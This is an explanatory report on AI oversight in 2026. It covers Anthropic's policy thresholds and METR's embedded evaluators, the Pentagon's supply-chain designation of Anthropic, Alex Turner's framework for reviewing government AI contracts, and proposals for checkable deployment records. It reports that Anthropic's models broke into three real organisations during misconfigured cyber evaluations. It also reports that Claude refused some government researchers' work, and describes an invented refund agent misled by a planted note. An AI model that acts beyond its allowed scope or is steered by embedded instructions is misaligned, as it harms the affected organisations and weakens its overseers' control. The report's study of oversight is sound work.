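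Readers can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster too. That danger is real, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for this threshold.

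### What changed when Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

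Anthropic has a good reason to act on forecasts. In an earlier version of the filing, it admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If it waited for clear benchmark results, the research it wanted to control would already have happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

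The May 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a similar finding under it would have required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place or stop. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to pursue unusually ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models. It must delay only if one of the competitor rules applies, and it would have trouble showing a clear lead while OpenAI is working towards its own automated AI researcher.

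The next Risk Report might not need an outside review. The policy requires one if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's determination depends partly on models that don't exist yet, so the company could say that no current model qualifies. It might not do so, since it has already allowed reviews that the policy did not require, including METR's reviews of the February and August reports.

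### The pauses in the summer of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The company announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning.

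No rule in version 3.4 appears to have required either step. The competitor rules apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic had not yet determined that a model had passed it. If Anthropic's safeguards differ from those described in its latest Risk Report, the policy requires it to record and report noteworthy changes, but not to stop work. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so one of those might have required more.

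The pauses support Anthropic's claim that it will stop when it thinks it should, even when no rule requires it. But the policy does not specify what kind of incident should lead to a pause or what must change before work resumes, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic stopped soon enough or restarted too early.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. By 15 October, the company had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

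Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that, to protect secrets, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

By mid-October, Anthropic had therefore kept the promise for METR, but only partly for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report under terms that require it to get Anthropic's approval before publishing. Work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was at an early stage, and talks with Hugging Face were continuing.

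METR's November studies began before this arrangement and were separate from it, so they don't show how well it works. The arrangement would be better judged by whether the embedded team can publish more of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. The July policy predates Amodei's promise, so unless the company adds the arrangement to the policy, it could remove the evaluators without violating the policy.

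## A proposed review body for government contracts at an AI company

The METR employees who work inside Anthropic can't see customer data, so they can't check what a government does with Claude. Anthropic has tried to limit that use through its contracts. In early 2026, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain.

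Google accepted looser terms, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal and published a framework for reviewing an AI company's government contracts. Under the framework, a review body could object to a contract but not block it, and staff would learn each year how often executives had gone ahead despite its objections. No company appears to have adopted the framework.

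### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon already contained both limits when the dispute began. A Pentagon memo of 9 January gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products, according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The blogger Zvi reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was willing to weaken some restrictions but insisted on some version of these two limits.

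The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. Turner argued at the time that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, so it permits much AI analysis of personal data. The Pentagon's directive also permits autonomous weapons that pass its senior reviews.

The Pentagon, which insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, was concerned that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will work, and a government answers to voters for its wars in a way that a software company does not. But the Pentagon could also have dealt with an unreliable supplier by buying from another one.

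On 27 February, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the Associated Press describes as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* called the rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

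OpenAI claimed that its contract protected the same limits. The wording quoted in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an assessment by a former CIA lawyer, allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or official policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy, so it could loosen the limit without renegotiating the contract.

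### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. In August, a federal court in California rejected the designation made under a defence procurement law. It found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

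On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It had "no quarrel" with the California decision but held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority cared about "what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

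The court relied partly on two incidents. Claude had declined to help some researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved Claude's refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

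The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, as Varona reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the government assembled the reasons in the file after it had already decided, so the file is poor evidence of why it made the decision.

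In the latest reported step, the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. It argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

### Turner's proposal to Google

In late February, Turner read press reports that Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes. He wanted the company to have a specific counteroffer, so he spent vacation days in March writing a 25-page proposal, with comments from experts in military and surveillance law. He suggested that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

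On 1 April, Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who asked him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never did. On 27 April, the press reported that Google had signed. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes a contract that lets the government use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner wrote that the contract mentions ethical limits but that its "should not" wording isn't binding.

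The version he later published could apply to any company that sells both AI and cloud computing. It covers sales to armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and immigration authorities, in the United States and abroad.

### Human control over each attack

The framework's first standard bars a company's AI from any system that selects and engages targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each engagement. An identifiable, accountable person must form an independent judgment about the target, the danger to bystanders and the law of armed conflict. A named commander or official must also bear overall responsibility for how forces use the system.

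The Pentagon's directive also requires "appropriate levels" of judgment, but it lets a commander exercise that judgment in advance by choosing an area and a time. The hypothetical patrol drone, which shoots intruders without an operator, could therefore pass the Pentagon's reviews but could not meet Turner's standard.

A person who only clicks "approve" would not satisfy the standard either. Reviewers would look at how many recommendations each person handles, how long each decision takes, the quality of the information and the design of the screen. Because the framework sets no fixed limits for these factors, reviewers could object to a thoughtless approval even if it met the five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, but they might disagree about how much time is enough.

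The standard covers force that injures or incapacitates without killing, and it applies even if the company supplies only one component of a targeting system. The company must also investigate how a customer plans to use its AI, so it can't avoid responsibility by not asking.

Automated defences may still fire at weapons and uncrewed vehicles in flight towards people or property. This exception is narrower than the directive's. A ship's gun could shoot down a missile under either rule. If it fired on its own at a crewed speedboat, it would break Turner's standard but might still be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

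The second standard, on surveillance, bars the company's AI from using bulk data to produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about people whom investigators had not already identified from individual facts. Data an agency buys from a broker counts as bulk data. Analyzing an individual American, or anyone on US soil, also requires legal process issued or approved by a judge. The rules for people abroad are looser, especially in war zones.

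Reviewers can't apply either standard unless they know what the customer intends to do. If a contract allows all lawful uses, the framework requires the customer to show its legal memoranda to the company's general counsel and to members of the review body who have security clearance. Both sides would choose a neutral auditor to check compliance.

Google apparently already has an internal ethics review, and Turner acknowledges that it sometimes stops projects, such as a bid for a drone contract. But he argues that Google can't weigh benefits against harms when it doesn't know what the government will do with Gemini.

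### Three deployment tiers

The framework limits what a customer may do according to how well the company can monitor the model and shut it off:

| Tier | Where the model runs | The company's control | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: company cloud | The company's own computers | It can monitor use, update safeguards and suspend service | Any use that meets both standards |
| 2: connected private cloud | The customer's site, with a permanent link to the company | The same, with access for company staff who have security clearance | Any use that meets both standards |
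| 3: isolated network | The customer's site, with no link | It can't see or stop use, but the licence expires after 12 months | Work such as logistics, translation and maintenance |

In the first two tiers, the company must be able to suspend service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to suspend service, and could choose a narrower restriction if suspending it would endanger troops. If a customer obstructs monitoring or audits, the company must suspend service within 15 days unless it regains enough access.

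A model for an isolated network would be built for one task, with its other abilities removed or degraded. Turner doesn't assume this removal is permanent. Turning a translation model into a targeting model, for example, only has to be hard enough that an agency would do better to get a different model. Researchers on the review body would reassess that difficulty every year.

These rules would exclude a lot of military work. Turner guesses that Google's classified deal puts Gemini on servers inside military networks that have no link back to the company. The framework would allow AI on an isolated network to plan fuel deliveries but not to select targets. A submarine crew out of contact for weeks could not use the company's AI to help choose targets, even if an officer considered every shot carefully.

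A network link doesn't guarantee useful monitoring either. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. A draft federal contract clause discussed in Lawfare would classify logs and other usage information as government data. It exempts purely technical data but doesn't clearly define which data qualifies. A company might therefore see that its servers were busy but be unable to keep the records that would reveal a violation.

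### Two review tracks

The review body would have seven members. At least four would be AI researchers or developers, two would come from teams that work on government contracts, and one would be an outside specialist, such as a lawyer or ethicist. The chief scientist would appoint the members and could remove any of them by giving the others a written explanation.

Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would need review before anyone signs them. The body would have ten business days and could issue a written hold to extend that by up to ten more. If it issued neither a hold nor an adverse finding in time, the contract could proceed.

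All other contracts could start at once, with a review within 15 business days. If that review found a possible targeting or profiling use, the contract would move to the stricter track. Contracts signed before the framework took effect would need a review within 180 days.

The rule on missed deadlines is surprisingly lenient because it treats the review body's silence as consent. Even Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, which is meant to speed up approvals, doesn't do that. The review body has some protection, because the ten days start only when it confirms that the documentation is complete, and it decides what counts as complete. It can also ask for temporary members if it has too much work.

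If fewer than four members remain, new contracts on the stricter track must wait until the chief scientist fills the vacancies. A missed deadline, by contrast, lets a contract proceed, so a company could get a risky contract through by overloading the reviewers but not by leaving most of their seats empty.

### What happens after an adverse finding

Suppose an army wants a model that suggests artillery targets to an officer, who has about 20 seconds to judge each one. The review body finds that the contract breaks the first standard because the officer has no time to make an independent judgment.

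The body has two business days to report the finding to the chief scientist. The chief scientist then has two more to either proceed or refer the matter to the chief executive, who may proceed or order changes. Nobody else in the company, including the head of sales, may override the finding.

The company can't sign until one of these two executives has either started to correct the problem or explained in writing why the contract should go ahead. The explanation has to address the specific finding, for example by arguing that other officers will already have examined each target. Another clause, which presumably applies to contracts already in force, gives executives 30 days to supply an explanation. If a company applied that clause to new contracts too, work could begin before anyone had written down a reason.

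If a majority of the body still disagrees after reading the explanation, it can write a reply, but the contract goes ahead. With five votes out of seven, the body must also send the file to a committee of the company's board within ten business days. The committee can ask for a briefing but doesn't have to act.

Referring a profiling contract to the board takes six of the review body's seven votes, so the two members from government contracting teams could block a referral by both voting against it. They must recuse themselves when their own team arranged the deal, and if both did, that might also block the referral, because only five members would remain and the framework doesn't lower the threshold. Turner wrote that he included the board referral partly so that he could give it up in negotiations, so he may not have considered it essential.

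The annual report to the company's AI staff would count the artillery contract as an override and state which executive level made the decision and whether the review body still objected. Reviewers would count each agency and end user separately, so a company couldn't hide ten disputed uses inside one large contract.

Under the framework, the body's one binding power is over the tools for monitoring and suspending use, which nobody may remove, change or bypass without its approval. It could stop the company from switching off the logs to please the customer, though it could not force the company to reject the artillery contract. The text isn't entirely consistent, because another clause appears to let the body refuse to renew the licence for a model on an isolated network.

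Executives could still change the body's powers or dissolve it, but they would have to give the AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved adverse findings. Turner had seen Google remove its ban on weapons work from its AI principles in February 2025, and wanted to make it harder to do something similar quietly.

The framework depends heavily on a chief scientist who appoints good reviewers. Dean left Google in August 2026, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind and took on a chief scientist title, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If Google had adopted the framework, Dean's powers over the review body would have passed to its chair. The framework doesn't specify whether a new chief scientist would then receive them.

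### Reviews of classified work

Only two or three of the seven members would have top-secret clearance. Turner wanted most members to have no clearance so that secrecy rules would not constrain them. The cleared members would examine a classified system and give the others an unclassified summary, including whether the system met the standard and why. All seven would then discuss the finding.

The other members would have to rely heavily on that summary. If they doubted it, a majority could order a second review by another cleared person, who might come from outside the company. The annual report would also state the number of cases in which secrecy prevented the whole body from making its own assessment.

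The framework treats these summaries as the company's own work and therefore outside the government's power to classify. This seems optimistic, because a summary of the artillery contract that mentioned the 20-second limit could reveal how the army operates, and officials might well classify it. A vaguer summary would be safer but would give the uncleared members less to judge.

The framework partly addresses this problem. The company would pay for an outside lawyer for any member the government accused of breaking secrecy rules, and the member could stop reporting if the lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk. But the government decides who receives clearance and access, so a company alone could not guarantee a meaningful review. Under the framework, the company should therefore refuse any contract in which secrecy would prevent it from monitoring and suspending use.

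### Confidential findings and visible totals

A non-voting company lawyer would attend every meeting of the review body so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege over the body's discussions and findings. Someone suing the company could not then demand them, but the company could still choose to show a court that it had been careful.

Turner offered this as a reason for executives to accept the framework. He cited a 2026 appeals court decision that upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Reviewers might also describe a danger more bluntly if, because of privilege, they don't expect a plaintiff to quote them.

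Attorney-client privilege could offer weaker protection than the framework assumes. American courts usually ask whether the main purpose of a communication was to obtain legal advice, and a lawyer's presence alone doesn't prove that it was. A company that disclosed the helpful parts of its record might also have to disclose the rest.

Privilege also limits what staff can learn, although the framework relies on their reaction to restrain executives:

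| Information | Reviewers and top executives | Staff on the project | Other AI staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding, the executive's explanation and the body's reply | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whether executives overrode a finding on a particular project | Yes | On request | No | No |
| Annual totals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An engineer on the artillery project could ask for its status and would get an answer within ten business days. The engineer would learn that the project broke the first standard and that, say, the chief executive had allowed it to continue. The engineer could then refuse, without penalty, to work on it. This right to refuse gives the finding some force even though the reasons stay secret, because the people who build the system may already understand what is wrong with it.

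Everyone else learns much less from the totals. Three overrides in a year might involve minor disagreements or systems that choose people to kill. A count of zero could mean that executives accepted every finding, or that the reviewers were too timid to make any. A member who resigned over a finding could tell staff the general nature of the disagreement, but not the details.

The list of annual statistics also omits contracts that proceeded because the reviewers missed their deadline. An overloaded body could let a dozen risky contracts through and still report no overrides. Publishing the number of contracts that proceeded this way would reveal no privileged information and would remove the easiest way to avoid review.

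### Whether a government would accept the terms

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and that Elon Musk's xAI would still have supplied its models. But he thinks refusing early might have helped Google form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. His framework would at least have given Google a clear reason to walk away.

Hassabis has a different objection. According to Turner, he doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis and prefers to rely on trusted people who take part in the decisions. Turner answers that those people face the same pressure, with worse incentives and less transparency. The Google contract partly supports Turner, since executives who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons held senior positions when the company signed it. But a review body without a veto might not have stopped the contract either.

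Replies to Turner's essay focused more on his conduct, and on whether the forum should feature such a personal piece, than on the review body. One reader had learned to watch for people who incur "zero cost for their signaling of moral principle". Under the framework, an executive would have to explain an override in writing, and it would be included in the annual count. That is a small burden unless employees are willing to act on this information.

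A commenter on *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post about OpenAI's contract, quoted procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman, who explained that a contractor usually can't terminate a contract just because the government has broken it. The commenter added that a company that terminated and then lost in court could owe heavy damages. The 72-hour suspension in Turner's plan would therefore need an explicit clause in the contract. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's AI deals reportedly use a type of agreement outside the usual procurement rules, so a company would have only the protections it had negotiated.

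The ruling against Anthropic makes it riskier for a company to ask for such a clause. The court accepted that a company's ability to alter its model could be a security risk, even if the company had good intentions. Under Turner's framework, which he published before the ruling, a company would keep the power to update safeguards and cut off service, and would object openly to some lawful uses. Adopting the framework could give the Pentagon similar grounds for excluding a company.

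The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* suggests that legislators instead create independent review bodies with security clearance and the authority to verify that contractual safeguards work in classified systems. Such a body would not depend on a supplier's bargaining power, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers.

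## Proposals for authorisation records that outsiders can check

An independent review body needs a record that it can check without taking the company's or agency's word for it. Two research proposals from 2026 specify what such a record should contain. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS), published in January, turns the evidence about a system into five scores and gives a digital certificate to systems that pass. Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED), published in November, ties each approval to evidence that can expire or become invalid. Neither paper reports that any organisation has used its proposal to approve a real system.

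### ADAS: five scores and a certificate

The method in *AI Deployment Authorisation* assesses deployments, not models, so a hospital and a port that used the same model would need separate certificates. Each deployment gets a score from 0 to 100 in five areas:

- **Risk:** how likely and how severe the harm could be.
- **Alignment:** how well the system's behaviour fits its intended goals, professional norms and regulations.
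- **Externality:** how much the system affects third parties, for example through discrimination or lost jobs.
- **Control:** how reliably people can override it or shut it down.
- **Auditability:** how complete its logs and data records are.

Before scoring, software checks that the file contains every required type of evidence. If something is missing, the application fails or goes to a person, depending on the policy. The software then compares the scores with thresholds for the country and type of use. In high-risk uses, every score must reach its threshold, so a low risk of discrimination can't make up for a faulty off switch. Where people's safety is at stake, the bottom of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold. If the threshold for control were 80, a system that scored 84, give or take 6, would fail.

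ADAS defines risk as expected harm, so a higher score should mean a more dangerous system, but approval requires a score at or above the threshold. Read literally, this rule could reject a system because its risk is too low. High scores are presumably meant to be good in every area, but the paper neither says so nor gives a formula for turning test results into scores.

ADAS has three outcomes: approval, approval with conditions and denial. But the published formula produces only approval or denial, and doesn't show when a condition can make up for a failed score. Reviewers would apparently have to decide that themselves.

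The record consists of two documents:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Audit package | The policy version, a description of the deployment, a list of all the evidence, test results, the five scores, the decision, and a digital fingerprint of each component |
| Certificate | The deployment's identity and permitted scope, the policy version, the decision and any conditions, the audit package's fingerprint, an expiry date, and whether the certificate is still valid |

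Neither list includes dissent or the name of a responsible official. The certificate carries a digital signature, so a reader could tell which authority issued it, but perhaps not who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

The certificate can become invalid if a serious incident occurs, the evidence proves wrong or incomplete, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or regulators change the thresholds. ADAS relies mainly on insurers for enforcement, because they could refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate. That might work for hospitals and ports, but an army that bears its own losses would not face that pressure. The paper reports no tests or working version.

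### R-BED: evidence that expires

In *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), reviewers divide the case for a system into separate claims, such as "the payment server rejects refunds above the limit", rather than give the system an overall score. They mark each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. Support applies only to the versions, conditions and period the tests covered, and reviewers may never treat an unresolved claim as safe.

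A register describes each piece of evidence. Its fields include:

- the claim that the evidence supports, and where to find the tests
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards
- the operating conditions, the date, the uncertainty and the person responsible
- a review date and, optionally, a firm expiry date
- the parts of the system on which the evidence depends, the events that would invalidate it, and the retest that would then be necessary

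Before testing a claim about a failure rate, the team must set the highest acceptable rate. The result supports the claim only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is within that limit. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A team needs 29 trials without a failure to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials must also resemble real use.

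Reviewers can decide to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision upwards, require repairs or stop it. Eight rules limit the first two choices:

1. The record must name the person who authorised the system and give a date and an expiry date.
2. It must list what would invalidate the approval and how anyone would notice.
3. Full deployment is impossible if evidence has refuted an important claim, or if the team hasn't shown that the system respects an absolute prohibition.
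4. Full deployment is also impossible while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.
5. A restriction must set limits on scope, scale, time and the people affected. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is still open, the record must also name a tested safeguard, outside the model, that blocks that route to harm.
6. A safeguard counts only if evidence shows that it works.
7. For severe or irreversible harm, some evidence must come from outside the team, and the approver can't be the evaluator or the business owner.
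8. Nobody may record the remaining risk as zero.

Rule 5 closes a common loophole. Releasing an unsafe product to 5% of customers limits the number of victims, but it doesn't reduce the danger to those customers. Reviewers also have to classify the possible harm as if there were no safeguards, whereas the British JSP 936 sets the level of approval by assuming the safeguards work.

When part of the system changes, the effect on each piece of evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that part:

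| The evidence's reliance on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose tests of whether the invented patrol drone recognises friendly soldiers depend critically on its recognition model. A major update to the model would invalidate the tests and leave the claim they support unresolved, so the approvers would have to reconsider their decision. Replacing the drone's battery would probably leave the tests valid. An approval must also expire no later than the evidence behind it. For the most closely monitored systems, the suggested maximum is 90 days, compared with three years in the Coons–Reed bill.

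The team itself declares what its evidence depends on, so it could leave out a part it expects to change often. R-BED also has no rule for many small patches that together amount to a major change, and leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

If an event causes severe or irreversible harm, the suggested response is to stop the system until reviewers have examined what happened. If a safeguard fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. Repeated near misses require repairs. An organisation may change these defaults.

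The only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a misleading note led it to request a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced attempts led to a payment, but the upper bound on the failure rate was still 13.7%, above the permitted 10%. The example uses a two-sided bound, which is slightly stricter than the formula above. After the team added an independent check on payments, 60 attempts without a failure reduced the bound to 6%. The agent still got only a 30-day pilot, because there was no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never went through.

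A published script reproduces the arithmetic. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has empirically validated any part of the method, and that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system.

### What a chain of hashes can prove

The digital fingerprint in an ADAS certificate is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes even a comma, the code changes completely, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same code.

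Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, link hashes into a chain in software that decides whether a company's AI agents may carry out particular actions. Each new hash is SHA256(previous hash ‖ new record), where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two together. A chain for a deployment review could work like this:

1. The software calculates a hash of the test report.
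2. When the safety officer adds an opinion, the software joins the first hash to the opinion and calculates a second hash from both.
3. When the approvers add their decision, the software joins the second hash to it and calculates a third.
4. The reviewers give a copy of the third hash to someone outside the organisation.
5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the outside copy.

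If someone has changed the number of failures in the test report from two to zero, the first hash will be different, and so will every hash after it. The outside copy is essential because a person who controlled all the files could alter the report and recalculate the chain.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report was true. A laboratory that invented 300 successful tests and then hashed its report would have a valid chain. *AI Deployment Authorisation* lists "fake audits" among the frauds that a hash mismatch would expose, but a mismatch would reveal only that someone had replaced or edited an audit, not that the audit was false from the start or that nobody had recorded a failed test. If Cruise had hashed the video it showed to California officials, the hash would have matched, and the officials still wouldn't have learned that the car moved again.

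*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If an honest case and a dishonest one leave identical records, a checker who sees only the record must give both the same verdict, so one verdict will be wrong. More checkers reading the same record won't help. The paper's example is a scientific reference, which can look complete whether or not the cited work exists. Only a literature search can show whether it does. One audit found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. For a weapon, the equivalent might be to repeat some of the tests or interview the people who ran them.

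### A pass that other raters did not reproduce

Even an honest, unaltered record may contain a score that other assessors wouldn't give. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much control a state has over a cyber weapon that chooses its own targets. The score is a weighted average of five factors: the ability to override the weapon (30%), understanding of the weapon (25%), the ability to predict its actions (25%), time to intervene (10%) and the ability to audit it afterwards (10%).

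The pass mark rises with π, the probability that the target is civilian. With the paper's illustrative settings, it is 0.7π + 0.28, or 0.875 for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian and 0.98 for one that is certainly civilian.

The paper scored eleven real operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states, and none got more than 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with a legal review, logged actions and an off switch got 0.91 and passed at the 85% setting.

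They then tested whether three separate instances of a large language model, acting as independent raters, would reach similar scores using the scoring rules and one-line summaries of each case. All three gave the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail. They also scored every real operation lower than the authors had, so those still failed. The authors had designed a panel of human experts but did not run it.

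The pass was fragile from the start. By the paper's calculations, taking 0.035 off each of the five component scores would eliminate it, while the real operations would need an extra 0.215 on each to reach the pass mark. A numerical gate of this kind can therefore be fairly reliable for rejecting very bad systems but unreliable for approving good ones.

An organisation that uses such a gate should have several people score each system independently and require it to pass by a margin larger than the scorers' usual disagreement. The confidence intervals in ADAS might not provide that margin if they measure only variation between test runs. An average can also hide a serious weakness. In the cyber-weapon method, a system with perfect marks in four areas and 0.60 for override would score 0.88 and pass, so Nayak and colleagues recommend also checking each area separately.

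The experiment doesn't prove that the authors' scores were wrong. The scoring rules give a lower mark where information is missing, and one-line summaries leave out a lot. The three raters agreed closely, but they were copies of one model and could easily have agreed on a mistake. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, warns that models trained on similar data share many of the same blind spots.

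### A decision record for the patrol drone

A useful record can be short. This one, for the patrol drone, fits on a page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Patrol drone with recognition model 4.2, guarding the north fence of one base |
| Decision | Conditional approval, 1 December 2026 |
| Approved by | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
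| Evidence | In 300 staged daytime approaches by friendly soldiers, the drone never fired. The limit, set before the trials, was one wrongful shot per 100 approaches |
| Open deficiency | Nobody has tested whether the drone recognises friendly soldiers in the dark |
| Condition | A timer outside the drone's software disconnects the gun from one hour before sunset until one hour after sunrise |
| Dissent | The safety officer would refuse approval until the drone has passed 3,000 trials, because about ten soldiers walk back past the fence each day |
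| Reason for proceeding | The approvers consider an attack on the base this winter more dangerous than the drone |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the recognition model changes |
| Hash of the full file | Sent to the inspector general on the day of approval |

With this page and the file behind it, an auditor could recalculate the hash to see whether anyone had altered the file since 1 December. The auditor could also check that the right officials had signed and, if the drone was still flying, that the approval had not expired. The drone's logs would show whether it had fired at night or with a newer recognition model.

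The auditor could also check the safety officer's argument. With 300 clean trials, the wrongful-shot rate could still be almost 1%. Ten soldiers a day for 90 days makes 900 approaches, so the evidence can't rule out about nine wrongful shots before the approval expires. The officer's 3,000 trials, if also clean, would lower that upper limit to about one. The approvers had received this objection, so they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them.

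The auditor could also see a gap in the condition. The timer deals with darkness but not with fog or heavy rain, and the page doesn't show whether the trials included either.

The auditor could not tell from the record whether the trials happened as described. The testers might have discarded a trial in which the drone fired, or asked the soldiers to walk slowly in clean uniforms. To find out, the auditor would need the original video, the soldiers' accounts or a new set of trials. The record also doesn't show that the timer works. The auditor could confirm that the team set its limit before the trials only if someone outside the team had received a hash of the limit by then.

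The same evidence could lead to different decisions under R-BED, depending on how the team worded its claim. The trials support a claim that the drone wrongly shoots at fewer than one in 100 friendly soldiers in daylight. Restricted use would then be possible if the timer had passed its tests and an independent team had produced some of the evidence. But 300 trials can't establish a claim that the drone must never shoot a friendly soldier. That claim would remain unresolved, and a timer that works only at night wouldn't block the danger by day, so rule 5 would prevent approval. An auditor should therefore check the wording of the claims as carefully as the results.

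### Overloaded reviewers and mechanical approval

The drone's record has three signatures, but it doesn't show how long the officials spent on the file. Li and colleagues argue that people who sign off on a system need evidence, time and the power to intervene. Without these, they may take the blame for a decision they didn't really control.

Review systems can refer many cases that don't need review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran their software on 150 invented cases based on European and Austrian rules, and it sent 50 of them to a human reviewer. Two people, judging the cases independently, both found that 30 of those 50 could have gone ahead without review. The researchers warn that teams with too many referrals may bypass the review or "approve mechanically", which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

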